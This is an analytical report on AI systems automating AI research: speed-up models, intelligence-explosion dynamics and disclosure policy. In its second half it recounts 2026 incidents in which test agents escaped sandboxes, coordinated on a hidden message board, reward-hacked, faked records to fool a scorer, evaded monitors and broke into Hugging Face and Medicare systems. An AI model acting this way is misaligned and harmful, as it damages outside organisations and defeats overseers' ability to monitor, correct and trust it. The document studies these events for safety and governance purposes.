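
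Safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research during one week in July. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model. The figures will be more useful as a series, because a share that falls over several years would be harder to explain away than a low share in a single week.

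### How much faster is the research?

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report addresses speed more directly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude led a quarter of the work that same month.

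These findings are compatible. Suppose the index measures shares of working time, and AI does its 26% instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research then takes 74% as long, which makes it only 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed, and 90% to increase it tenfold. In practice, AI also speeds up work that people still direct. If the other 74% went 1.5 times as fast, the total speed would roughly double.

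The end of the scale deserves the most attention because, by the same arithmetic, a fall in the human share from 10% to 5% could double the speed of research, though it would look minor on a chart. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that one part of the remaining human work, code review, has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. A company under pressure could remove this constraint by reviewing less, which would increase both its speed and its oversight gap.

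People also disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood guesses that about fivefold would be enough, if that meant staff did their work five times as fast. By that estimate, a fourfold gain would nearly double progress, which is one reason Redwood doubts that the gain is real. The disagreement matters a great deal for lead time, and outsiders can't settle it without better data from inside the company.

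On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a Help Net Security report, adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

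The two companies' measures are difficult to compare because OpenAI reports the kind of task its system can do, whereas Anthropic reports what fraction of its work Claude leads. Both companies report on themselves and have reasons to skew the result in either direction, since a high figure impresses investors and recruits and a low one may keep regulators away.

### Returns to research effort

If AI eventually does all the research, whether progress accelerates will depend on whether the AI workforce grows faster than improvements become harder to find. In September, Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, set out what researchers know about this. The key quantity is the "returns to research effort", or *r*.

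If research effort grows by 10% a year for a long time, the quality of AI software eventually grows by *r* times 10% a year. Under full automation, better software also increases research effort, because a company can run more AI researchers on the same computers. If *r* is 1.4, 10% growth in effort leads to 14% growth in quality, which raises growth in effort to 14%, and growth keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.8, growth falls from 10% to 8% and then to 6.4%, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at the same rate. Bostrom's 2014 equation also relates progress to effort and difficulty, but here researchers have tried to estimate the numbers.

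Ho and Whitfill, whose work the paper cites, estimated *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which points to acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

The projection of a tenfold speed-up comes from this equation:

**rate of improvement = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ**

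*A* is software quality and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Under full automation, effort is proportional to quality, so the rate of improvement is proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β). The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which rises with quality only if λ is larger than β, meaning that *r*, defined here as λ ÷ β, is above 1.

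Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They add up the times for nine doublings and get about 17 months, or roughly 1.5 years. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

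Most of those months would look fairly calm. The first four doublings take 12.5 months, and by then progress is only about three times as fast as at the start. The other five take less than five months. A government that spent the first year confirming that progress was accelerating would have used up most of its time. These months are also counted from full automation, and nobody knows whether or when that will happen.

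The figure of 1.40 for λ is somewhat doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed at about 1.39, the same method would give roughly 23 months instead of 17. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would fall just below 1 and progress wouldn't accelerate.

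Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The historical data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so gains from bigger computers may have inflated the estimates of *r*. The estimates also use the number of paper authors as a stand-in for research effort, and they measure training efficiency, though the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the cost of running them. Leaving out improvements made after the main training stage could bias the estimates downward. The result of tenfold in 1.5 years is therefore worth planning for but too uncertain to rely on as a forecast.

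### The other frictions

The estimate of *r* covers only diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues discuss three other frictions that could slow the loop, but there is less evidence about them.

OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, per day. If an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, the same computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. But these researchers would also need computing power for experiments and data for training. The limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, since small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones well. Data may be less of a problem in AI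 research than in biology, because an AI agent can change a program and measure the result immediately.

Some AI research tasks may resist automation, and by Amdahl's law even a few of them could greatly limit the overall speedup. In one theoretical model, sufficiently rapid automation could overcome this limit, but there are no data on which tasks will remain unautomated.

Some processes are also slow, such as training a leading model, which can take three months or more. A company might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after training, though it is unclear how much progress this would allow.

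### Why faster growth need not run away

In the projection above, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects infinite software quality, but the result raises the question of how explosive such growth could really be. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied this question in August. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, starts from a common equation:

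**d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r***

The left side is the rate at which capability, *A*, rises. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter and capability reaches infinity on a definite date, which Ord calls "singular" growth. For example, if *r* is 2, *k* is 1 per year and capability starts at 1, capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the year, when the formula gives infinity.

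Ord defines *r* as the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues define it as λ ÷ β in the September paper. Both definitions put the boundary at 1, and both give 1.39 when λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They can also differ a lot. If λ were 0.8 and β 0.4, *r* would be 2 in the September paper and 1.4 in Ord's.

Ord then asks what happens if the rate of growth can depend on capability in any way, which he writes as *f*(*A*). The time needed to pass through each level of capability is 1 divided by the speed at that level. Adding up these times from the starting level, *A*₀, gives the condition for growth without limit in finite time:

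**∫ from *A*₀ to ∞ of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*) must be finite**

Growth must also stay positive throughout. The condition shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a particular date. If *f*(*A*) is *A* × log(*A*), capability rises extremely quickly but would take infinite time to reach infinity. Equations that use a fixed power of *A* leave out this possibility, because in them any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

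The biggest change comes when Ord accounts for how long each round of improvement takes. When a model finds a better way to train models, the discovery doesn't raise capability until somebody trains a successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the improvements are.

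Growth can be singular only if the generation time, which is the time each improvement takes, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first improvement takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the time keeps halving, infinitely many improvements fit into four years. If the times are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity. Ord proves that in this model growth is singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an unlimited one. Each improvement can be small, or even smaller than the last.

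He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A model can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better training methods take months, and a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. He finds it plausible that research would speed up as machines replaced people, settle into much faster exponential growth once the generation time could fall no further, and finally level off.

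This makes the September projection look less smooth. By its ninth doubling, software quality doubles in about two weeks. A three-month training run would then have to deliver about six doublings at once, a 64-fold improvement, unless most of the gains came from quicker methods. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stage of training and for reinforcement learning. If generation time suddenly fell from three months to two weeks, that would be a warning sign even if the latest model looked unremarkable.

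### Three months of growth

Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a particular date. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would grow as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is finite at every date. The simpler equation would imply from the same three months that ability would become infinite at some date.

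Nobody can tell from those three months which kind of growth is happening. The condition for singular growth depends on *f*(*A*) at every level of capability up to infinity, and three months of data cover only the levels already reached. Growth that is slow now could become explosive later, or explosive growth could fade. Measurements over any limited period therefore cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless people assume a particular form for the equation. Ord still counts accelerating growth as some evidence for an explosion, but he adds that existing measures of ability are rough, so it will be very hard to tell the two kinds of growth apart near the boundary between them.

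Extending his example with invented numbers shows how much this uncertainty affects lead time. Suppose the danger level is 100 times the ability reached at the end of the third month.

| What happens after the third month | Time until ability is 100 times higher | Infinite on a definite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 30% a month | 17.6 months | No |
| Growth keeps rising by ten points a month | 8.3 months | No |
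| The next doubling takes 2.6 months, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last | 9 months | Yes, after 10.6 months |

The curve heading for infinity reaches the danger level slightly later than one that is not. The next few doublings matter more for lead time than the distant shape of the curve. Proving that growth will never be singular would offer little comfort, and Ord doesn't claim otherwise. He notes that even if AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would have to absorb a decade of change every year.

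CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion in *When AI Builds AI*. It finds that extreme scenarios may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out, but that better indicators would still be valuable. Such indicators can at least show whether the generation time is falling and whether each doubling is coming sooner than the last.

### Do experiments set the pace?

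A more sceptical argument is that intelligence can't speed up research beyond the rate at which researchers can test ideas. Luuk (2026) developed this argument in November, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, with a formula and a simulation. An agent has a pool of ideas, and a fraction *r* of them would work. This *r* is unrelated to the other two. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best idea instead of guessing at random, so its chance of testing an idea that works is β + (1 − β) × *r*.

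Suppose that one idea in ten would work. An agent with an intelligence of 0.1 tests a good one 19% of the time, and an agent with 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so the second is 4.8 times as fast. If good ideas were extremely rare, the advantage would approach but never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times. Every test takes the same time whoever chooses it. When Luuk made each test 100 times slower in the simulation, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. (The two settings also differed in other ways.)

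The limit of nine follows from the way Luuk defines intelligence. In the model, a more intelligent agent chooses better from a pool of ideas but can't invent a quicker test. Real researchers sometimes do invent quicker tests, for instance by finding a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one. The floor is more convincing than the limit, because some tests take a long time. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, however well the drug was chosen.

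Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests can run quickly and in parallel. Much AI research is digital, so this exception applies to much of the feedback loop. But a three-month training run is still a slow test, and scarce computers limit how many a company can run. The argument may therefore be stronger as a reason to think a new superintelligence would need time to master biology or manufacturing than as a reason to think AI research will stay slow.

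The simulation also suggests a way to keep some lead time. When certain steps needed slow authorisation, the more intelligent agent's advantage in the digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. It had been wasting almost no time, so a compulsory wait slowed it proportionally more. A company could require human approval before an AI launches a large training run, though the delay would be expensive and the company would have to keep the rule even while it was falling behind a rival.

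### What outsiders can see

An AI company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it. Outsiders might then see steady product releases while the work inside the company had changed completely. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

They want policymakers to consider making standardised reports on automation mandatory. To estimate *r* properly, an auditor would need to know how a company divides its research budget among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI researchers. Few outsiders have these figures. The paper also raises the possibility of placing auditors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors, and of requiring independent tests before a company uses a new model internally.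 Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Voluntary arrangements like this can help, but they cover only the companies that choose them.

Some secrecy is reasonable. How a company divides its computing power could reveal its strategy to competitors, and a description of how an AI got past its monitors could help someone repeat the method. In March, Chan and colleagues suggested that governments receive the most sensitive indicators in confidence, possibly as industry-wide averages. Other researchers could estimate headcounts and computing use from public sources.

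Averages would protect companies, but they could hide a company that is close to fully automating its research. If AI led 20% of the research at four companies and 90% at a fifth, the average would be 34%, and an official who saw only that number might conclude that full automation was still far away. For early warning, the government needs at least the highest figure, and soon enough to find out which company it came from.

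## June to December 2026: incidents as warnings, and the response

An incident can serve as a warning only if people notice it and then act on it. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems several times, and the dates of these incidents show how long it took people to notice and to act.

### How long it took to notice

The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability, and ran the agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

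Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged a different run of the same hacking test. Staff investigated, and on 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they learned this when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had collected and heard that it had already done so. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

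Companies took much longer to disclose other incidents. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest of these incidents was in April, up to four months before the disclosure.

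The Hugging Face case probably came to light faster because its victim noticed the damage and said so publicly. An agent that only reads a file leaves much less to notice. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those incidents may have been trivial, but the Medicare case shows that OpenAI's monitoring in June could miss a serious one.

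An 84-day delay would use up about a third of the eight months' notice in the earlier example before anyone started deciding what to do.

### The signs before the attack

In the Hugging Face case, some OpenAI staff had seen what the agents were doing weeks before the attack, so slow detection was not the company's main problem. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to break through the restriction and failed. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note on a shared server, asking any agent that had the missing file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.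 By 26 May, information from the board had helped agents reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw both the board and the forbidden internet access.

Agents took administrator control of the server on 26 June, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it, and responders only then discovered how much control the agents had. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the gaps they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out and started a new message board.

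OpenAI therefore had about 46 days from the first sighting of forbidden internet access to the start of the attack, and 14 days from the June alert. That would have been ample time to stop one test. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

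The June alert was easy to dismiss because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Once the responders knew where the activity came from, it may have seemed harmless. Another team had seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about it or realise why it mattered.

Commercial pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that no new safeguards followed comes from the employees,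 whom it did not name.

OpenAI could have avoided all of these difficulties by making a rule beforehand. Suppose it had decided in April that any unauthorised internet access would halt the run until somebody had found the cause. That rule would have halted the run on about 26 May. Nobody would have had to judge how worrying the access was, persuade a busy executive or risk looking foolish. The rule would also have halted some harmless runs, but losing a few days of one test is minor compared with what OpenAI stopped later.

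OpenAI's repairs in early July also dealt with the server more than with the agents' behaviour. Staff wiped the old messages, but the company had trained one of the models while the message board was running. That model may have learned that such boards exist and are useful, and wiping the server could not undo this.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in the messages and in about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

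Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. For perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs, this was impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any code obtained the wrong way. Much of what they did next was meant to fool this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

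OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes they had already calculated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on a real company to get past a check that did not exist.

OpenAI's own report emphasises a slightly different motive, finding solutions online, but on both accounts the agents were cheating on a test. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined at the busiest time. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. The two aims overlap, and the researchers had no time to check the classification carefully.

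The agents also recognised that people would object. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope of the task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Such doubts seldom changed what the agents did, though one declined to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this an attempt to manipulate a real person. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what was going on, but none that tried.

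Many agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 20% showed clear interest in this, and about 7% faked some entries, though only in small trials as far as the researchers could see. Whenever an agent gave a reason for the tampering, it was to fool the scorer. Agents often planned how to get past automated security checks, but they very rarely wrote about hiding from people and did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning.

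### Was this a treacherous turn?

The attack does not fit Bostrom's treacherous turn well, because OpenAI's models did not wait until people could no longer stop them. They had been trying to get past barriers since May, often without success and in places where staff could see them. They wrote down their plans in fairly plain language. They were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were holding back for a larger goal.

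OpenAI has a simpler explanation, "reward hacking", in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's training had sometimes encouraged this. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it exactly and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the attack.

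Greater persistence made this more dangerous. OpenAI wrote in a July post that a new model often kept looking for ways around barriers that would have made its previous models stop and return to the user. People at Hugging Face had a similar impression. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

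The closest match in Bostrom's book is the machine built to please its sponsor. Its goal stays the same, but as it becomes more capable, it finds worse ways to pursue that goal. If this is what happened at OpenAI, earlier models may have stopped at barriers only because they gave up sooner, and their good behaviour was poor evidence that later models would stop too.

The attack also gives some support to people who expect bad behaviour to become visible while it is still clumsy. Agents misbehaved for two months before they seriously harmed outsiders, and they left a detailed record. That is good news about these models, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that hides its goals well, because such a model would not leave a message board behind. The incidents people hear about will tend to come from systems that hid their behaviour badly or did not try to hide it.

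The agents' coordination weakens the hope that somebody would notice a sign if many systems were misbehaving. That hope depends on the systems giving themselves away independently, and these agents were far from independent. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others, and most of those that came across the board during the attack quickly joined in. None of the roughly 1,200 agents reported the others. They also built tools for falsifying records, and a tool that fools a scorer might also fool a human investigator.

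The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI asked the researchers to concentrate on the week from 7 to 13 July, so they did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not question the model behind most of the attack. The records were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would trace the misbehaviour to specific training runs and could take weeks or months. For now, reward hacking by very persistent models explains the evidence better than a hidden long-term goal does.

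### What the companies stopped

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible. On 20 July it stopped the hacking test and began removing the test from all its systems. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. Broader pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed.

| Company and time | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks |
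| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The main training stage of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

These stops were partial. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued other research and work on its products during the August pause. But OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

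OpenAI responded much faster in September than it had in May, when staff saw agents reach the internet and work continued. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and says its pause began that day.

OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangement, in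 which training and testing take place offline.

The public therefore learned that training had resumed about three weeks after it restarted. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI restarted training based on its own judgement that its repairs were good enough.

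At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That is a better example of early warning than the pauses, since OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model. The gap before a later Astra model was short, though. Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models on 19 November.

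### An essay, an accord and a second essay

The pace of AI development became a public issue in the autumn. It was the subject of a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and of an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on 12 September. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI was open to slowing down voluntarily together with other laboratories.

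It matters that companies slow down together, because one that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a rival, as Anthropic argued in February when it dropped its pledge to pause. Even if all the companies want to slow down, each needs some way to know that the others are doing so, and a government could provide one.

The American government chose not to. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. Around the same time, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Auditors could help detect incidents sooner if the companies let them see enough, but the accord does not oblige anyone to stop when an auditor finds a problem.

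On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would put off the main training stage of its next flagship model from November to January, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports. He said the company had decided to require a higher standard of safety for the next generation than it could yet meet, and stressed that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

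Amodei also asked for a federal law, because he no longer thought voluntary measures were enough. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly, and a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

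A rule about internal use would address the weakness exposed that summer. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law covering only commercial products would not have applied to it.

### Do warning shots lead to action?

People who think that warning shots work can cite considerable evidence. Two leading companies stopped valuable work, and OpenAI reacted to a breakout in September far faster than it had in May. The heads of both companies then publicly proposed limits on their own industry. They did this without general agreement about the danger, which Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay had treated as necessary for much action. Hugging Face had been the main victim, yet its head, Clément Delangue, said in November that he considered the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", as Exame's *CEO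 da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports. People who disagreed with him about extinction could still agree that agents should not break into other companies.

Sceptics can reply that the stops were short, partial and voluntary. OpenAI's two general pauses in training add up to about 25 days, while the best pause in Bostrom's 2026 scenario lasted 1.3 years. OpenAI also spent much of its time on containment, which makes an escape less likely but doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for one. By the middle of November both companies were selling new flagship models.

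The short pauses are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI had particular faults to repair, and eleven days may have been enough. A company that kept its computers idle for a year after a configuration error would be spending too much on a small problem. Restarting before the repairs worked would be more worrying, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done this.

The events before July give the sceptics a stronger argument. By the end of May, OpenAI had evidence that its agents would cross a barrier to finish a task and would help one another do it. The attack in July added evidence that they would harm outsiders, but much of the difference was that there was now a victim and a lot of publicity. If companies respond much more readily to damage than to evidence, early warning will fail in the cases where it matters most, because the damage from a superintelligence might leave nobody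 able to respond.

The September pause counts against the bleakest version of this argument, because OpenAI stopped after only a small breakout. An earlier, serious attack seems to have made the company quicker to act on minor signs. Nobody knows how long that will last once memories fade and a rival releases something better, and other companies may not become as cautious until they have a serious attack of their own.

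Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last. Her worry is plausible, because a more capable group of agents could be harder to notice and shut down. Chan and colleagues use the same incident to illustrate how people might lose control. They warn that stronger systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are difficult to contain. In July, OpenAI could still end the danger by switching off its own machines.

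Some critics of OpenAI want a law requiring companies to admit independent investigators whenever an incident passes a severity level set in advance, much as airlines must after a crash. This would help with both detection and action, because investigators could examine the months before an incident and the company could not choose which week they looked at. The law would still apply only after something had gone wrong.

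Anthropic's delay is the best evidence so far that a company will hold back a powerful model without an incident to prompt it. The evidence is limited, though, because the delay is only six weeks and Anthropic could afford to wait, having raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing less than two weeks before announcing it. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if its progress on security is not good enough by January. If Anthropic did so while its rivals kept training, it would be giving up something it badly wanted because of evidence alone.
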